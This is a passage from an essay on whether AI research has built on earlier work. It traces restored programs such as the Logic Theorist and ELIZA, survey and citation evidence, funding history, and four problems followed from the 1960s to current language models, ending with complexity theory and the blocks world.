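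With the help of two AI systems, Shrager eventually traced the last fault to a routine for copying lists. His version matched the manual's description but differed slightly from the original, which was on punched cards from 1962. Changing one line fixed the program. The published description therefore explained the program but was not quite good enough to reproduce it.

Reusing the method was much easier. A programmer had already published a version of the Logic Theorist in Lisp in 1968, and Shrager thinks rewriting its algorithms in a modern language would suit an introductory course. A field can therefore keep a method after losing the program that used it. Shrager's restored program also allows a test that was impractical in 1957. He limited each proof to 20,000 interpreter steps, after which the program would not start a new subproblem. Raising the limit would show how many of the seven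 failures came from too little computing and how many from the method.

The history of ELIZA, the conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, is similar. ELIZA looks for a keyword in the user's sentence and fits other parts of the sentence into a stock reply. If someone types "my foot itches", it may answer "Why do you say your foot itches". Weizenbaum published an article about it in 1966, with the full script of replies for its best-known role, a psychotherapist, but without the code. In 2021, Shrager and an MIT archivist found a printout of the code among Weizenbaum's papers.

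In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) reported how they got ELIZA working in December 2024 on an emulated IBM 7094 with MIT's original operating system. Several functions were missing, including one that had no documentation. They worked out from the rest of the code that it sorted characters into 14 categories. They also corrected one wrong character deep in the supporting code. In the end, 96% of the code they ran was exactly as they had found it.

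The restored ELIZA reproduced the famous conversation from the 1966 article except in two places. Both differences involved a feature that the article describes but the printout lacks, which rewrites a phrase before looking for a reply. The printout seems to be from an earlier version, so the differences do not show that Weizenbaum misreported his program. Running the program also exposed a bug that would have been very hard to find by reading the code. If the user types a number, as in "you are 999 today", the program treats the number as a location in memory and usually crashes.

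They also found a complete "teaching" mode, which the article mentions in one sentence. In a demonstration, the user adds a rule for sentences that begin with "hi" and then types "hi to all my friends". ELIZA replies "Your friends", because its rule for "my" has a higher rank. The user has to raise the rank of "hi" by hand before the new rule takes effect. Teaching ELIZA meant editing its rules, although the article's wording could suggest something closer to learning.

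People copied ELIZA despite these gaps. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the company BBN, read the article and wrote a close imitation in Lisp. It spread so widely through the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, that for fifty years people believed the original had been written in Lisp. In 1977 a magazine printed a short version in BASIC, a language for home computers, which led to hundreds more. The published description was therefore enough to reproduce the idea, but the copies don't show cumulative progress, because most of them did roughly what the original had done.

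### What researchers reported in 1990

The three programs may not be typical, because they are famous and somebody had kept their code. Paul Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, studied a much larger sample in *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1991). It covered 150 of the 160 papers from a leading American conference in 1990. One person read all 160 and omitted ten that he did not understand or that did not fit the categories.

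The reader answered 16 questions about each paper. Six were about its purpose, such as whether it presented a formal model, an algorithm or a working system, and whether it analysed what it presented. The rest were about the support it gave for its claims, such as a single example, repeated trials or a comparison.

| What the paper contained | Papers | Share of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one example | 133 | 89% |
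| Trials beyond the examples | 63 | 42% |
| Any demonstration of performance, coverage or comparison | 45 | 30% |
| A hypothesis or prediction | 25 | 17% |
| A comparison of the performance of techniques | 24 | 16% |
| A follow-up to probe a result | 18 | 12% |
| An unexpected result | 8 | 5% |
| A negative result | 4 | 3% |

These figures support McCarthy's and McDermott's complaints about how researchers reported their work. If only one paper in six compares techniques, a later researcher often can't tell which one to build on. And if almost nobody publishes a negative result, others are likely to repeat the same failures.

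Cohen also found that the field had split into two groups with different methods. In 104 papers, researchers presented models or algorithms, usually with abstract examples or none, and the blocks world was still one of their test problems. In 37 papers, researchers built larger systems for more realistic tasks. Researchers combined a system with a model or an algorithm in only eight papers, about 5%. They stated a prediction or examined a result further in five of these eight, compared with 22% of the papers on models and algorithms and 11% of those on systems.

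More than these eight papers combined theory with experiment. About 30% of the papers on models and algorithms, or roughly 31, also demonstrated performance. But most papers in that group that ran trials did so outside any larger system, so their results are weak evidence of whether the methods would work in one. The builders of large systems had systems to test in, but only 36% of their papers that described repeated trials demonstrated how well the system performed.

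The survey also contains some evidence of accumulation. In 72 papers, researchers defined, extended, generalised or distinguished formal models. Some extended constraint satisfaction, the family of methods that includes Waltz's elimination procedure, to problems whose constraints change. Researchers can improve a theory in this way without running trials.

One person made all the category judgements, and nobody checked whether a second reader would agree. The survey also covers only one year, so it cannot show whether practice had improved since the 1960s. The closest thing to an earlier figure is in Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, where a former AI researcher recalls that the typical experiment in the older AI papers ran the program on "three small inputs" and got the desired outputs. The 42% of papers with repeated trials may represent progress, but this comparison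 is weak because it relies on one person's memory of what was typical.

### What citations can show

Researchers who used earlier work should often have cited it. In *Neurons Spike Back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) used citations to trace the rivalry between neural networks and symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit facts and rules. They mapped which authors were cited together in later papers and compared the two camps' influence over time. Neural networks were prominent early on, then symbolic AI dominated for decades, and then neural networks returned. According to Cardon and colleagues, while symbolic AI dominated, its camp mocked and ostracised researchers who worked on neural networks.

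The pattern suggests that AI had at least two lines of research, which could accumulate separately. A researcher in one line might start again on a problem that researchers in the other had worked on for years. But a drop in one line's share of citations does not mean that its work stopped, because the share also falls when the other line grows faster.

Citations are also an unreliable measure of reuse. An author may cite a book to reject it, or because everyone in the field cites it. People also reuse a great deal without citing anything. The hobbyists who copied ELIZA from a magazine had no reason to publish a paper. The *Meaningness* essay points out that hash tables, a standard way of looking up data quickly, once counted as an advanced AI technique. Programmers now use them every day without mentioning AI. Establishing reuse requires comparing the programs or methods themselves, as Shrager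 and the ELIZA team could.

### Why neural networks disappeared from AI textbooks

The best-known early neural network was the Mark I Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s with US military funding. The historian Thomas Haigh describes it in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM. A camera with 400 light sensors fed signals through a layer of 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs. The machine trained on examples, strengthening some weights and weakening others to improve its answers. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book showing that a single layer of weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns.

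A simple case shows the kind of limit they meant. A single unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and responds if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. Suppose the unit should respond when exactly one of two lights is on.

1. With both lights off, the total is zero and the unit must stay silent, so *t* cannot be less than zero.
2. With only one light on, the unit must respond, so each weight must be greater than *t*.
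3. With both lights on, the total is the sum of the two weights, which is greater than 2*t* and so also greater than *t*. The unit responds when it should not.

No choice of weights can avoid this limit. Adding a second layer of weights removes it, but researchers then needed a good way to train both layers.

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Mikel Olazaran questioned the official account that researchers abandoned neural networks because Minsky and Papert's proofs showed the networks had no future. He argued that the proofs left room for other conclusions, and that this conclusion prevailed because symbolic AI was becoming established, with its own funding and authority. When neural networks revived in the 1980s, people reinterpreted the proofs and rewrote the history.

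The proofs were correct, so part of the problem really was difficult. But they did not show that networks with more layers would fail, so researchers had a better reason to look for a training method than to give up.

Haigh found that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s, while engineers, psychologists and specialists in pattern recognition continued to work on related ideas. In 1986 two psychologists, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton, and their colleague Ronald Williams popularised a method for training neural networks with several layers. In 1994 the head of an AI group at Manchester University told Haigh, then a student, that neural networks were the most recent of the field's few successes. They were more than thirty years old by then, but AI departments had forgotten that part of their history.

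### How money could end a line of work

A sponsor may stop paying for research because it fails or because priorities change. The historian Jon Agar reached this kind of conclusion about Britain in *What is science for?* (2020), a study of the Lighthill report. Agar found that the Science Research Council had steered Lighthill before he wrote his apparently independent assessment. He also traced Lighthill's criticisms to his career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. A researcher with a promising theory but no immediate use for it would do badly under that standard, however hard the problem was. The British cuts therefore cannot be taken as a simple verdict on AI's results, although Lighthill's motives do not make his argument about the combinatorial explosion wrong.

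The field as a whole did not collapse when British funding did. In an earlier column, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), Haigh argued that AI kept growing through the 1970s despite setbacks in particular places. His later column puts the peak of 20th-century interest in the 1980s. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999. Attendance measures interest rather than discoveries, but the field's size in the 1980s would be hard to reconcile with a general collapse a decade earlier.

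The decline after 1986 also shows that losing funding can interrupt research without stopping it at once. Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which left fewer opportunities for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, who are often the people who learn how a program works and extend it. When a group can't hire them, its methods may survive only in papers, and the cases of AM and the Logic Theorist show how much a paper can leave out.

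Some firms that had called their rule-based programs "expert systems" in the 1980s sold the same basic idea as "business logic" in the 1990s, so part of the apparent decline of expert systems was a change of name. IBM paid for speech recognition research in the 1970s because it hoped to create a new market for its large computers. Its researchers trained their system on text that included 100 million words of legal documents, which IBM had typed into computers for its defense in antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed all night for each sentence. IBM did not regard the work as AI, so a history based only on AI funding would miss it.

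Researchers can separate the effects of money from those of difficulty by comparing groups that worked on similar problems with different funding. In the mid-1970s, the MIT laboratory admitted that extending SHRDLU's abilities to larger worlds had not been straightforward. It still had its American defence funding at the time, so British funding cuts cannot explain that failure.

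## Four problems followed from the 1950s and 1960s to today

Following a single problem for sixty years helps show whether researchers built on earlier solutions, since a survey of one year's papers or a restored program covers only one point in time. Symbolic integration, geometry proof, algebra word problems and machine translation all had working programs by 1964, and researchers still write programs for all four.

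### Symbolic integration

Symbolic integration means finding a formula whose derivative is a given function. A program can differentiate by applying fixed rules, but integration, as schools teach it, depends on spotting a useful substitution, so it was a natural subject for heuristic search. Slagle's MIT thesis, *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus* (1961), presented a program called SAINT. It first checked whether a problem matched one of its stored standard forms. If not, it applied transformations, each of which produced a new problem, and then worked on whichever open problem looked simplest.

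SAINT solved 84 of the 86 problems that Slagle gave it, in an average of 2.4 minutes. It failed on x√(1 + x) and cos √x. One of its successes took 11 minutes:

| Function to integrate | Next step |
|---|---|
| x⁴ / (1 − x²)^(5/2) | Substitute x = sin y |
| sin⁴y / cos⁴y | Rewrite as a tangent |
| tan⁴y | Substitute z = tan y |
| z⁴ / (1 + z²) | Divide |
| z² − 1 + 1/(1 + z²) | Integrate each term |

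The last line gives z³/3 − z + arctan z. Undoing the substitutions turns this into x³ / (3(1 − x²)^(3/2)) − x/√(1 − x²) + arcsin x.

The table shows only the steps that led to the answer. After the first substitution, a program can also rewrite the problem with cotangents, or substitute z = tan(y/2), which turns it into 32z⁴ / ((1 + z²)(1 − z²)⁴). All these moves are valid, and SAINT could not determine in advance which would lead to something it could solve. It generated 13 subgoals on this problem.

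Joel Moses, another MIT student, wrote a successor called SIN. Moses (1967) reported in *Symbolic Integration* that SIN solved all 86 problems and needed two subgoals and less than nine seconds for the integral above. Most of the gain in speed came from a somewhat faster computer and from running SIN mostly as compiled code, which a machine executes directly, while SAINT was mostly interpreted. Moses estimated that under equally good conditions SIN would be only about three times as fast as SAINT, because both programs spent most of their time simplifying formulas.

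The drop from 13 subgoals to two is more informative about the method. SIN worked in three stages, starting with one quick method that solved 45 of the 86 problems. If that failed, a routine called FORM searched the problem for clues, such as sin x, and used them to choose among eleven specialised methods. SIN tried slow, general methods last, and only two of SAINT's problems needed them.

Moses wrote that SIN's methods were quite similar to SAINT's, but he could drop the search because he had better tools. To integrate cot⁴x, for example, a program can substitute y = tan x, which leads to 1/(y⁴(1 + y²)). SAINT could not integrate that fraction, so it needed the alternative substitution y = cot x. SIN did not need the alternative because Moses had taken over a package for such fractions from MATHLAB, an algebra system written at the MITRE Corporation. In a shorter memo with the same title,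 Moses described a purely algorithmic program that solved all but two of the problems SAINT had solved, which showed that most of SAINT's test set did not require search.

SIN also solved integrals that a physicist needed for his research. Harold McIntosh had used a table of integrals to work out eleven fairly difficult ones for a paper. Moses had to extend SIN before it could solve them and give the answers in the form McIntosh wanted, but it then exposed minor errors in McIntosh's results. Moses hoped that SIN would mark a return to complex subjects, which he thought AI researchers had recently avoided in favour of general mechanisms tested on toy problems.

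#### What the theory made unnecessary

A program that knows what form the answer must take can avoid guessing at substitutions. In the 1830s the mathematician Joseph Liouville proved that if a function has an integral made of ordinary functions, that integral consists of functions already present in the problem, plus constant multiples of logarithms of such functions. (With complex numbers, arcsin is also a logarithm.) For the integral that took SAINT 11 minutes, this suggests the template

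(ax³ + bx) / (1 − x²)^(3/2) + c arcsin x,

where a, b and c are unknown numbers. Differentiating the template and setting the result equal to x⁴ / (1 − x²)^(5/2) gives one equation for each power of x:

- From x⁴: c = 1
- From x²: 3a + 2b − 2c = 0
- From the constant term: b + c = 0

So c is 1, b is −1 and a is 4/3, which gives SAINT's answer with the first two terms combined. The program solves three linear equations and makes no choices. SIN already had one method of this kind, which guessed the form of the integral and then worked out the coefficients.

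In the late 1960s, Robert Risch outlined a procedure that either finds such an integral or proves that none exists. For example, e^(x²) has no such integral. By Liouville's theorem, the integral would have to be r·e^(x²), where r is a ratio of polynomials. Setting the derivative of this expression equal to e^(x²) gives r′ + 2xr = 1. If r is a polynomial, 2xr has a higher degree than r′, so the left side cannot be the constant 1. If r has a denominator, differentiation raises the power of that denominator and no other term cancels it, so no r works. A search program that fails to integrate e^(x²) does not prove that the integral doesn't exist.

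This looks like the kind of lasting result that Marr wanted, but implementing Risch's algorithm took considerable time and effort, according to *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (Corless, Norman and colleagues, 2025), which notes that four important papers on it appeared as late as 1979. Every implementation also has a permanent limit, because the procedure has to recognise when an expression equals zero. Daniel Richardson proved at about the time of Risch's work that no program can do this for every expression in a class that includes the absolute value.

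#### From MACSYMA to present systems

In the autumn of 1968, Moses, William Martin and Carl Engelman began to combine their three earlier programs into MACSYMA. Marr later counted MACSYMA as a success, although he dismissed SAINT. Unlike SHRDLU, MACSYMA was meant for other people to use. *Coded conduct* (Dick, 2020) examines the extensive printed training materials that taught mathematicians and scientists how to use it.

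By then symbolic computation was moving out of AI. Its researchers had formed their own professional group in 1965 and held their first conference in 1966. Corless and colleagues estimate that the field now has about a thousand active researchers and a million dedicated users, though they warn that both figures could be wrong by a factor of ten.

The *Symbolic Integration* page of Maxima, a free descendant of MACSYMA, claims that all major algebra systems still follow SIN's three-stage design, but that claim is probably too broad. *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration* (2026) classes the free system FriCAS as fully algorithmic, with the most complete open-source version of Risch's procedure for functions built from exponentials and logarithms. Mathematica and Maple mix theory with heuristics, and usually begin with a simplified form of Risch's method that fills in a template as above. Work on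 the theory also continues. *Parallel Integration over Simple Radical Extensions in Mixed Towers* (2026) tests a new method against FriCAS and its ancestor AXIOM on problems that contain roots.

Machine learning entered the subject in 2020, when Guillaume Lample and François Charton trained a neural network to write down integrals directly. It was highly accurate on their test problems and solved some that standard systems could not solve in the time allowed. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) explains why this is weaker evidence than it seems. Up to 74% of the test expressions differed from training examples only in a constant or a sign. A fairer test would use the independent collection of more than 72,000 problems built for Rubi, a rule-based integrator. The network also learned from examples that Lample and Charton had produced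 with an existing algebra system, so it depended on the older work it appeared to replace.

Other researchers use machine learning to choose among known methods. Maple has 12 ways to integrate and tries them in a fixed order until one succeeds. Four of them have simple checks that rule out unsuitable problems. In 2024 Rashid Barket and colleagues trained networks to predict which method would give the shortest answer, and later to predict whether a method would apply. The learned checks were more accurate than Maple's own, and an analysis of one of them revealed a gap in the hand-written check. FORM had already used clues to choose methods in 1967. Barket and colleagues worked on the same problem with a better way of finding the clues, and they used methods accumulated from earlier work.

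### Geometry proof

Herbert Gelernter's 1959 IBM program proved theorems from school geometry by working backward from the goal, much as the Logic Theorist did. To prove two sides equal, it might try to prove that they were matching sides of congruent triangles. It checked each subgoal against a diagram first, to avoid trying to prove that two triangles were congruent when the diagram showed they were not. If it got stuck, it could draw a new line between existing points.

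In the late 1970s, the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün replaced the search with algebra. His approach is easiest to see in a simple theorem, that the diagonals of a parallelogram cut each other in half:

1. Give the corners coordinates: (0, 0), (b, 0), (b + d, e) and (d, e). Call the point where the diagonals cross (x, y).
2. Because the point lies on one diagonal, xe = y(b + d). Because it lies on the other, (x − b)e = y(d − b).
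3. Subtract the second equation from the first. This leaves be = 2by, so y = e/2, provided that b is not zero.
4. Put this value back into the first equation. It gives x = (b + d)/2, provided that e is not zero.

The point (x, y) is therefore the midpoint of both diagonals. The two provisos rule out a "parallelogram" that has collapsed into a line. Wu's procedure does this for much longer lists of equations. It orders them so that each introduces one new unknown, eliminates the unknowns from the statement to be proved, and checks whether anything is left over. In 1988 Shang-Ching Chou published a collection of 512 theorems that his program had proved this way.

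Wu drew on the algebra of Joseph Ritt and took nothing from Gelernter. Ritt had also worked on the theory of integration that Risch turned into a procedure. So theory did accumulate, but in mathematics, and the first AI program contributed little to it. But the proofs from Wu's method are long calculations that people can't learn much from, and the intermediate formulas can become enormous.

Readable proofs came back in the 1990s, when Chou, Xiao-Shan Gao and Jing-Zhong Zhang wrote programs that start from the given facts and apply geometric rules until nothing new follows. Google DeepMind built on this work in AlphaGeometry, announced in January 2024. AlphaGeometry's deduction engine derives everything it can from the figure. If the results do not include the required statement, a neural network suggests a point to add, and the engine tries again. The network was trained on about 100 million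 artificial examples, which the engine helped generate. The network's role resembles that of Gelernter's routine for drawing a new line, although AlphaGeometry does not descend from his program.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the best school students. DeepMind reported that Wu's method had solved 10. Later in 2024, Shiven Sinha and colleagues ran Wu's method again and got 15. When they combined it with the older deduction rules, it solved 21 on a laptop, with five minutes for each problem. In late 2025, a program called HAGeo reportedly solved 28 of the 30 with hand-designed rules for adding points and no neural network. AlphaGeometry's neural network therefore contributed less than the first comparison suggested. But the problems had been public for almost two years by the time of HAGeo's result, and people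 who design rules by hand can fit them to a well-known test.

Who graded a result also matters, because companies have a commercial interest in medals.

| System and date | Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry, January 2024 | 25 of 30 past geometry problems | Its developers |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | 28 of 42 points on that year's IMO | Two mathematicians with IMO experience, for DeepMind |
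| AlphaGeometry 2, February 2025 | 42 of 50 past geometry problems | Its developers |
| Gemini Deep Think, July 2025 | 35 of 42 points on that year's IMO | The IMO's own coordinators |
| OpenAI's experimental model, July 2025 | 35 of 42 points on that year's IMO | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |

Only the Gemini score in this table is an official grade. The proofs behind the other scores are public, so outsiders can check them, and mathematicians found no serious faults. The IMO scores are weak evidence about geometry, since each year's paper had only one purely geometric problem among its six, but the results show more clearly how the method changed. In 2024, people first had to translate the problems into a formal language. The 2025 systems were general language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, without a deduction engine for geometry.

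### Algebra word problems

STUDENT, Daniel Bobrow's 1964 MIT thesis project, solved problems like this one: The number of customers Tom gets is twice the square of 20 per cent of the number of advertisements he runs, and he runs 45 advertisements. How many customers does he get?

STUDENT treated "the number of customers Tom gets" and "the number of advertisements he runs" as the names of two unknowns. It replaced phrases such as "is", "twice" and "the square of" with the corresponding operations, which produced two equations. Twenty per cent of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and twice that is 162, the number of customers. The program needed no information about customers or advertising. If the problem had mentioned "his 45 ads" instead, STUDENT might well have failed to match that phrase with "the number of advertisements he runs".

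Eugene Charniak extended this line of work to calculus with CARPS, a program for problems about rates of change. According to HOPL's *SIN*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of programming languages, CARPS incorporated features of Moses's integrator, a direct case of one AI project reusing another. But the programmer still had to supply the patterns for reading English, and each new way of phrasing a problem required more of them.

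In 2014 Nate Kushman and colleagues collected 514 algebra problems from a tutoring website and had a program learn the patterns from examples. It extracted equation templates from the training problems, such as "one number plus another equals a total", and learned to choose a template and fill its slots with numbers and unknowns from the text. It answered almost 70% of the problems correctly. Like STUDENT, the program turned words into equations, but it did not use STUDENT's hand-written rules. It could solve a problem only if the equations fit a template from the training set.

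Good scores sometimes had little to do with reading the problem, though few people had suspected this from the ordinary scores. In 2021 Arkil Patel and colleagues deleted the question from each word problem, leaving only the story. Programs of the time still gave the expected answer to a large fraction of them, because they could often predict the calculation from the kind of story.

The same year, OpenAI released GSM8K, a benchmark of 8,500 school problems that take two to eight steps to solve. OpenAI's best system then solved a little over half. By early 2025 leading models scored above 95%, and some of their remaining errors were due to mistakes in the answer key. When Joshua Vendrow and colleagues at MIT corrected the test questions, the number of errors by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 45 to two, out of about 1,200 questions.

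A model may score well on a published test because it has memorized the problems, so several groups have tested models on new or altered ones. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems in the same style as a published test. Some families of models did noticeably worse on these, but the strongest models did about as well as on the published problems. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed names and numbers in existing problems. The models they tested scored lower when only the numbers changed, though the drop was often small for the best models.

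They also added clauses that sound relevant but are not. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because size doesn't affect the count, but several models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Accuracy on such problems fell by up to 65%, though by less than a fifth for OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model tested. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that adding an unrelated remark about cats to the end of a mathematics problem made a reasoning model several times more likely to answer wrongly.

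These failures show that the models of 2024 and 2025 did not always identify which facts mattered, but not that they could only match patterns, since a program limited to that should also have failed badly on Zhang's new problems. The leading models of 2026 are better at mathematics in general, and the altered problems have been public long enough to appear in their training data. Testing these models fairly requires newly written distractions.

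### Machine translation

The six grammar rules in the Georgetown demonstration of 1954 covered tasks including ordering words and choosing between two meanings of a Russian word. Extending the system meant adding to its 250 words, and each new word could have several meanings, depending on the words around it.

In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that rules about neighbouring words would never be enough for machine translation. In his example, a little boy looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." An English reader knows that the pen is an enclosure for children, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. To translate "pen" correctly, a program needs information about how large these things usually are. Bar-Hillel thought the program would need something like a universal encyclopedia, and he called the idea of supplying one "utterly chimerical".

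ALPAC, the advisory committee behind the American funding cuts of 1966, had the more practical complaint that human translators were cheaper and not in short supply, and that people had to correct the machine's output before it was of much use. Work continued elsewhere on a smaller scale. The company Systran, whose founder had worked on the Georgetown project, supplied rule-based systems to the US Air Force and the European Commission in the 1970s. In Canada, a program called Météo, like DENDRAL, reached full scale by keeping to a narrow task. It translated weather forecasts from 1977, and did it well because forecasts use few words and few kinds of sentence.

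The largest break came around 1990. The speech recognition group at IBM applied its statistical methods to translation. Peter Brown and colleagues used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* that made the following product as large as possible:

P(*e*) × P(*f* given *e*)

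The first factor measures how likely *e* is as an English sentence, and the second how likely a translator would be to turn *e* into *f*. The program estimated both by counting words and word pairs in the text, so nobody had to write grammar rules or a dictionary. Later systems counted short phrases instead of single words, and Google offered such a system to the public from 2006.

Neural networks replaced the phrase tables between 2014 and 2017. Researchers discarded most of the statistical code but kept the collections of translated text, the automatic scores for comparing systems and the annual contests. Statistical systems had estimated which French word corresponded to which English word, and in 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues adapted this idea by letting a network learn a softer form of matching, called attention. Attention is now the central component of large language models,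 so work on translation supplied a method to the rest of AI.

The networks also overcame much of the problem Bar-Hillel raised without anyone writing his encyclopedia, because they learned much of the necessary knowledge from ordinary text. Translating his sentence correctly proves little today, because it appears in so many textbooks. New sentences whose meaning depends on the size or use of familiar objects are a better test.

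Claims of success in machine translation have repeatedly depended on the test. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional translators on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli and colleagues then showed evaluators whole documents instead of single sentences, and the evaluators clearly preferred the human translations. Translated sentences may each read well alone but use different words for the same thing. The annual WMT contest, in which people judge competing systems on fresh texts, now includes general language models. Its organisers titled their 2024 report "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". In 2025 they called for harder test sets, because many texts were no longer difficult enough to distinguish the best systems. Quality still varies widely by language and is generally lowest for languages with little translated text to train on.

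### Comparing the four histories

| Problem | First program's cases | Later cases | Kept from earlier work | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | 86 calculus problems | Over 72,000 in the Rubi collection | Substitution methods, program code, Liouville's theory | Broad search for a substitution |
| Geometry proof | School theorems | Olympiad problems | Ritt's algebra; deduction rules of the 1990s | Gelernter's program; in 2025, also the formal language |
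| Word problems | A restricted form of English | Thousands of freely worded school problems | The plan of turning words into equations, until language models | Hand-written patterns, then learned templates |
| Translation | 250 words, six rules | General text in many languages | Translated texts, scoring methods, word matching | Rules of grammar, then phrase tables |

Integration is the clearest case of cumulative progress, since each system up to MACSYMA reused methods or code from the one before. Word problems are the best example of repetition, because the language models that now solve them use almost nothing from STUDENT. Translation had one real restart, around 1990, and has built steadily on its data and tests since then. Later researchers did not build on the first geometry program, but they did build on the ones that followed.

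Four histories can't show how common each pattern is. These four were possible to follow because each has a famous early program and a successful recent one, so a problem that everyone abandoned in 1975 would have been left out. Answers to three of the four are also unusually easy to check. Researchers and learning programs can find their mistakes by differentiating an integral, verifying a proof or comparing a number with the answer key. There is no such check for understanding a story or tidying an unfamiliar kitchen, and a sample that included them might show much less progress.

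The problems themselves also changed. One lesson from SAINT, SIN and Risch's procedure, according to lecture notes from MIT, is "Character of the problem changes as knowledge evolves". Slagle wanted to study how problem-solving works and compared his program with first-year students. Moses wanted an expert integrator, and Risch wanted to know whether an answer exists. Gelernter's program produced a proof that a pupil could follow, while Wu's established only that the theorem was true.

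A later version of a problem can be easier in some respects. GSM8K uses far more varied English than STUDENT could read, but its problems need only arithmetic, whereas STUDENT could solve simultaneous equations, so we would learn little about progress in algebra by comparing STUDENT's results with scores on GSM8K. Moses avoided this difficulty by giving SIN the same 86 problems that Slagle had given SAINT and working out how much of the improvement came from the computer. Few later researchers in any of the four subjects compared their programs so carefully with the ones they were replacing.

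## What complexity theory proves about difficulty

If AI progressed slowly because its problems are hard, it should be possible to say how hard they are without citing the programs that failed on them. Computational complexity theory, a branch of mathematics, does this for some problems. It studies how fast the work of solving a problem must grow as the cases get larger, whatever the method.

### Cook, Karp and NP-hardness

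Complexity theorists usually count a problem as easy if some method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the case's size, n, such as n³. At a million steps a second, a method that takes n³ steps finishes a case of size 50 in an eighth of a second, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 36 years.

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In *P Versus NP*, the computer scientist Richard Karp gives the example of a jigsaw, where it seems hard to decide whether the pieces fit together but easy to verify a finished arrangement. Most specialists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

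Stephen Cook's 1971 paper *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* connected this question to logic. It proved that a polynomial-time method for deciding whether a formula is a tautology, meaning it is true whatever its letters stand for, would yield one for every problem in NP. The Logic Theorist and the first of Wang's provers had worked on formulas of this kind.

For any problem in NP, the proof takes a program that checks proposed solutions and turns its computation into a formula. Each letter in the formula stands for a statement such as "at step 12, memory cell 7 holds a 1". The formula requires that every step follow from the previous one and that the program finally accept the proposed solution. Some choice of true and false for the letters makes the formula true exactly when the problem has a solution. If the problem has no solution, the formula's negation is a tautology.

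In *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems*, Karp (1972) used translations like this one, called reductions, to connect many practical problems of packing, routing and scheduling. He showed that either all of them have polynomial methods or none does. Johnson (2012) writes in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012* that Leonid Levin reached the basic concept independently of Cook, and that Karp was the first to show how widely it applied.

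A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. If P and NP differ, no polynomial method solves every case of such a problem. This result concerns how the work grows with the size of the case, so it does not show that any particular case is hard. The Logic Theorist took 12 minutes to prove "Not (P or Q) implies not P", but the formula has only two letters, so a table with four rows is enough to check that it is always true. A formula with 100 letters needs about 10³⁰ rows, but a program may not need the table if the formula has a helpful structure. An NP-hard problem may also have nearly perfect solutions that are easy to find. In a later comment on his paper, Karp wrote that the "surprising success of many heuristics" remained a mystery.

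### Counting the blocks world

The blocks world, the setting of SHRDLU, includes both easy and hard problems. In the simplest version, all the blocks are the same size and the table has room for all of them. A move takes the top block of a tower and puts it on the table or on another tower.

A row of *n* labelled blocks can be ordered in *n*! ways, and it can be split into *k* towers by cutting it at any *k* − 1 of its *n* − 1 gaps. The number of arrangements is the product of these two counts divided by *k*!, because the order of the towers on the table does not matter. Three blocks can form one tower in six ways, two towers in six ways and three towers in one way, for a total of 13. Helmert (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the totals for up to 18 blocks.

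| Blocks | Arrangements | Most moves needed by the simple rule below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 5 | 501 | 8 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 18 |
| 18 | about 589 million billion | 34 |

The representation can make the problem look even larger. *Exploring and Searching the State Space* (2018), a set of lecture slides, uses a standard description of the blocks world for planning programs. For five blocks, it has 41 statements that can each be true or false, giving about 2.2 trillion combinations. A program that starts with every block on the table can reach only 866 of them, which are the 501 arrangements plus 365 states in which a robot hand is holding a block. Nearly all the others are impossible, such as A being on B while B is on A.

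A simple procedure solves all of these problems without searching. A block is misplaced if it, or any block below it, is not where the goal requires. The procedure first moves every misplaced block to the table, working from the top down, and then builds the goal towers from the bottom up.

The rule moves each misplaced block at most twice and never moves the others. Any plan has to move each misplaced block at least once, so the rule's plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one. The figures in the last column are two less than twice the number of blocks, because at least one block starts on the table and at least one ends there.

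The guarantee depends on leaving correctly placed blocks alone. Suppose a tower of ten blocks is right except that the top block belongs on the table. Following the rule takes one move, while a program that first dismantled the whole tower would take 17.

### Why the shortest plan is hard to find

Gupta and Nau (1992) proved in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. They had asked several prominent planning researchers how hard the problem is when the goal fixes the position of every block. Some thought it was obviously easy, and others thought it was obviously difficult. Experts' impressions of difficulty were therefore unreliable even for a problem they had used for twenty years.

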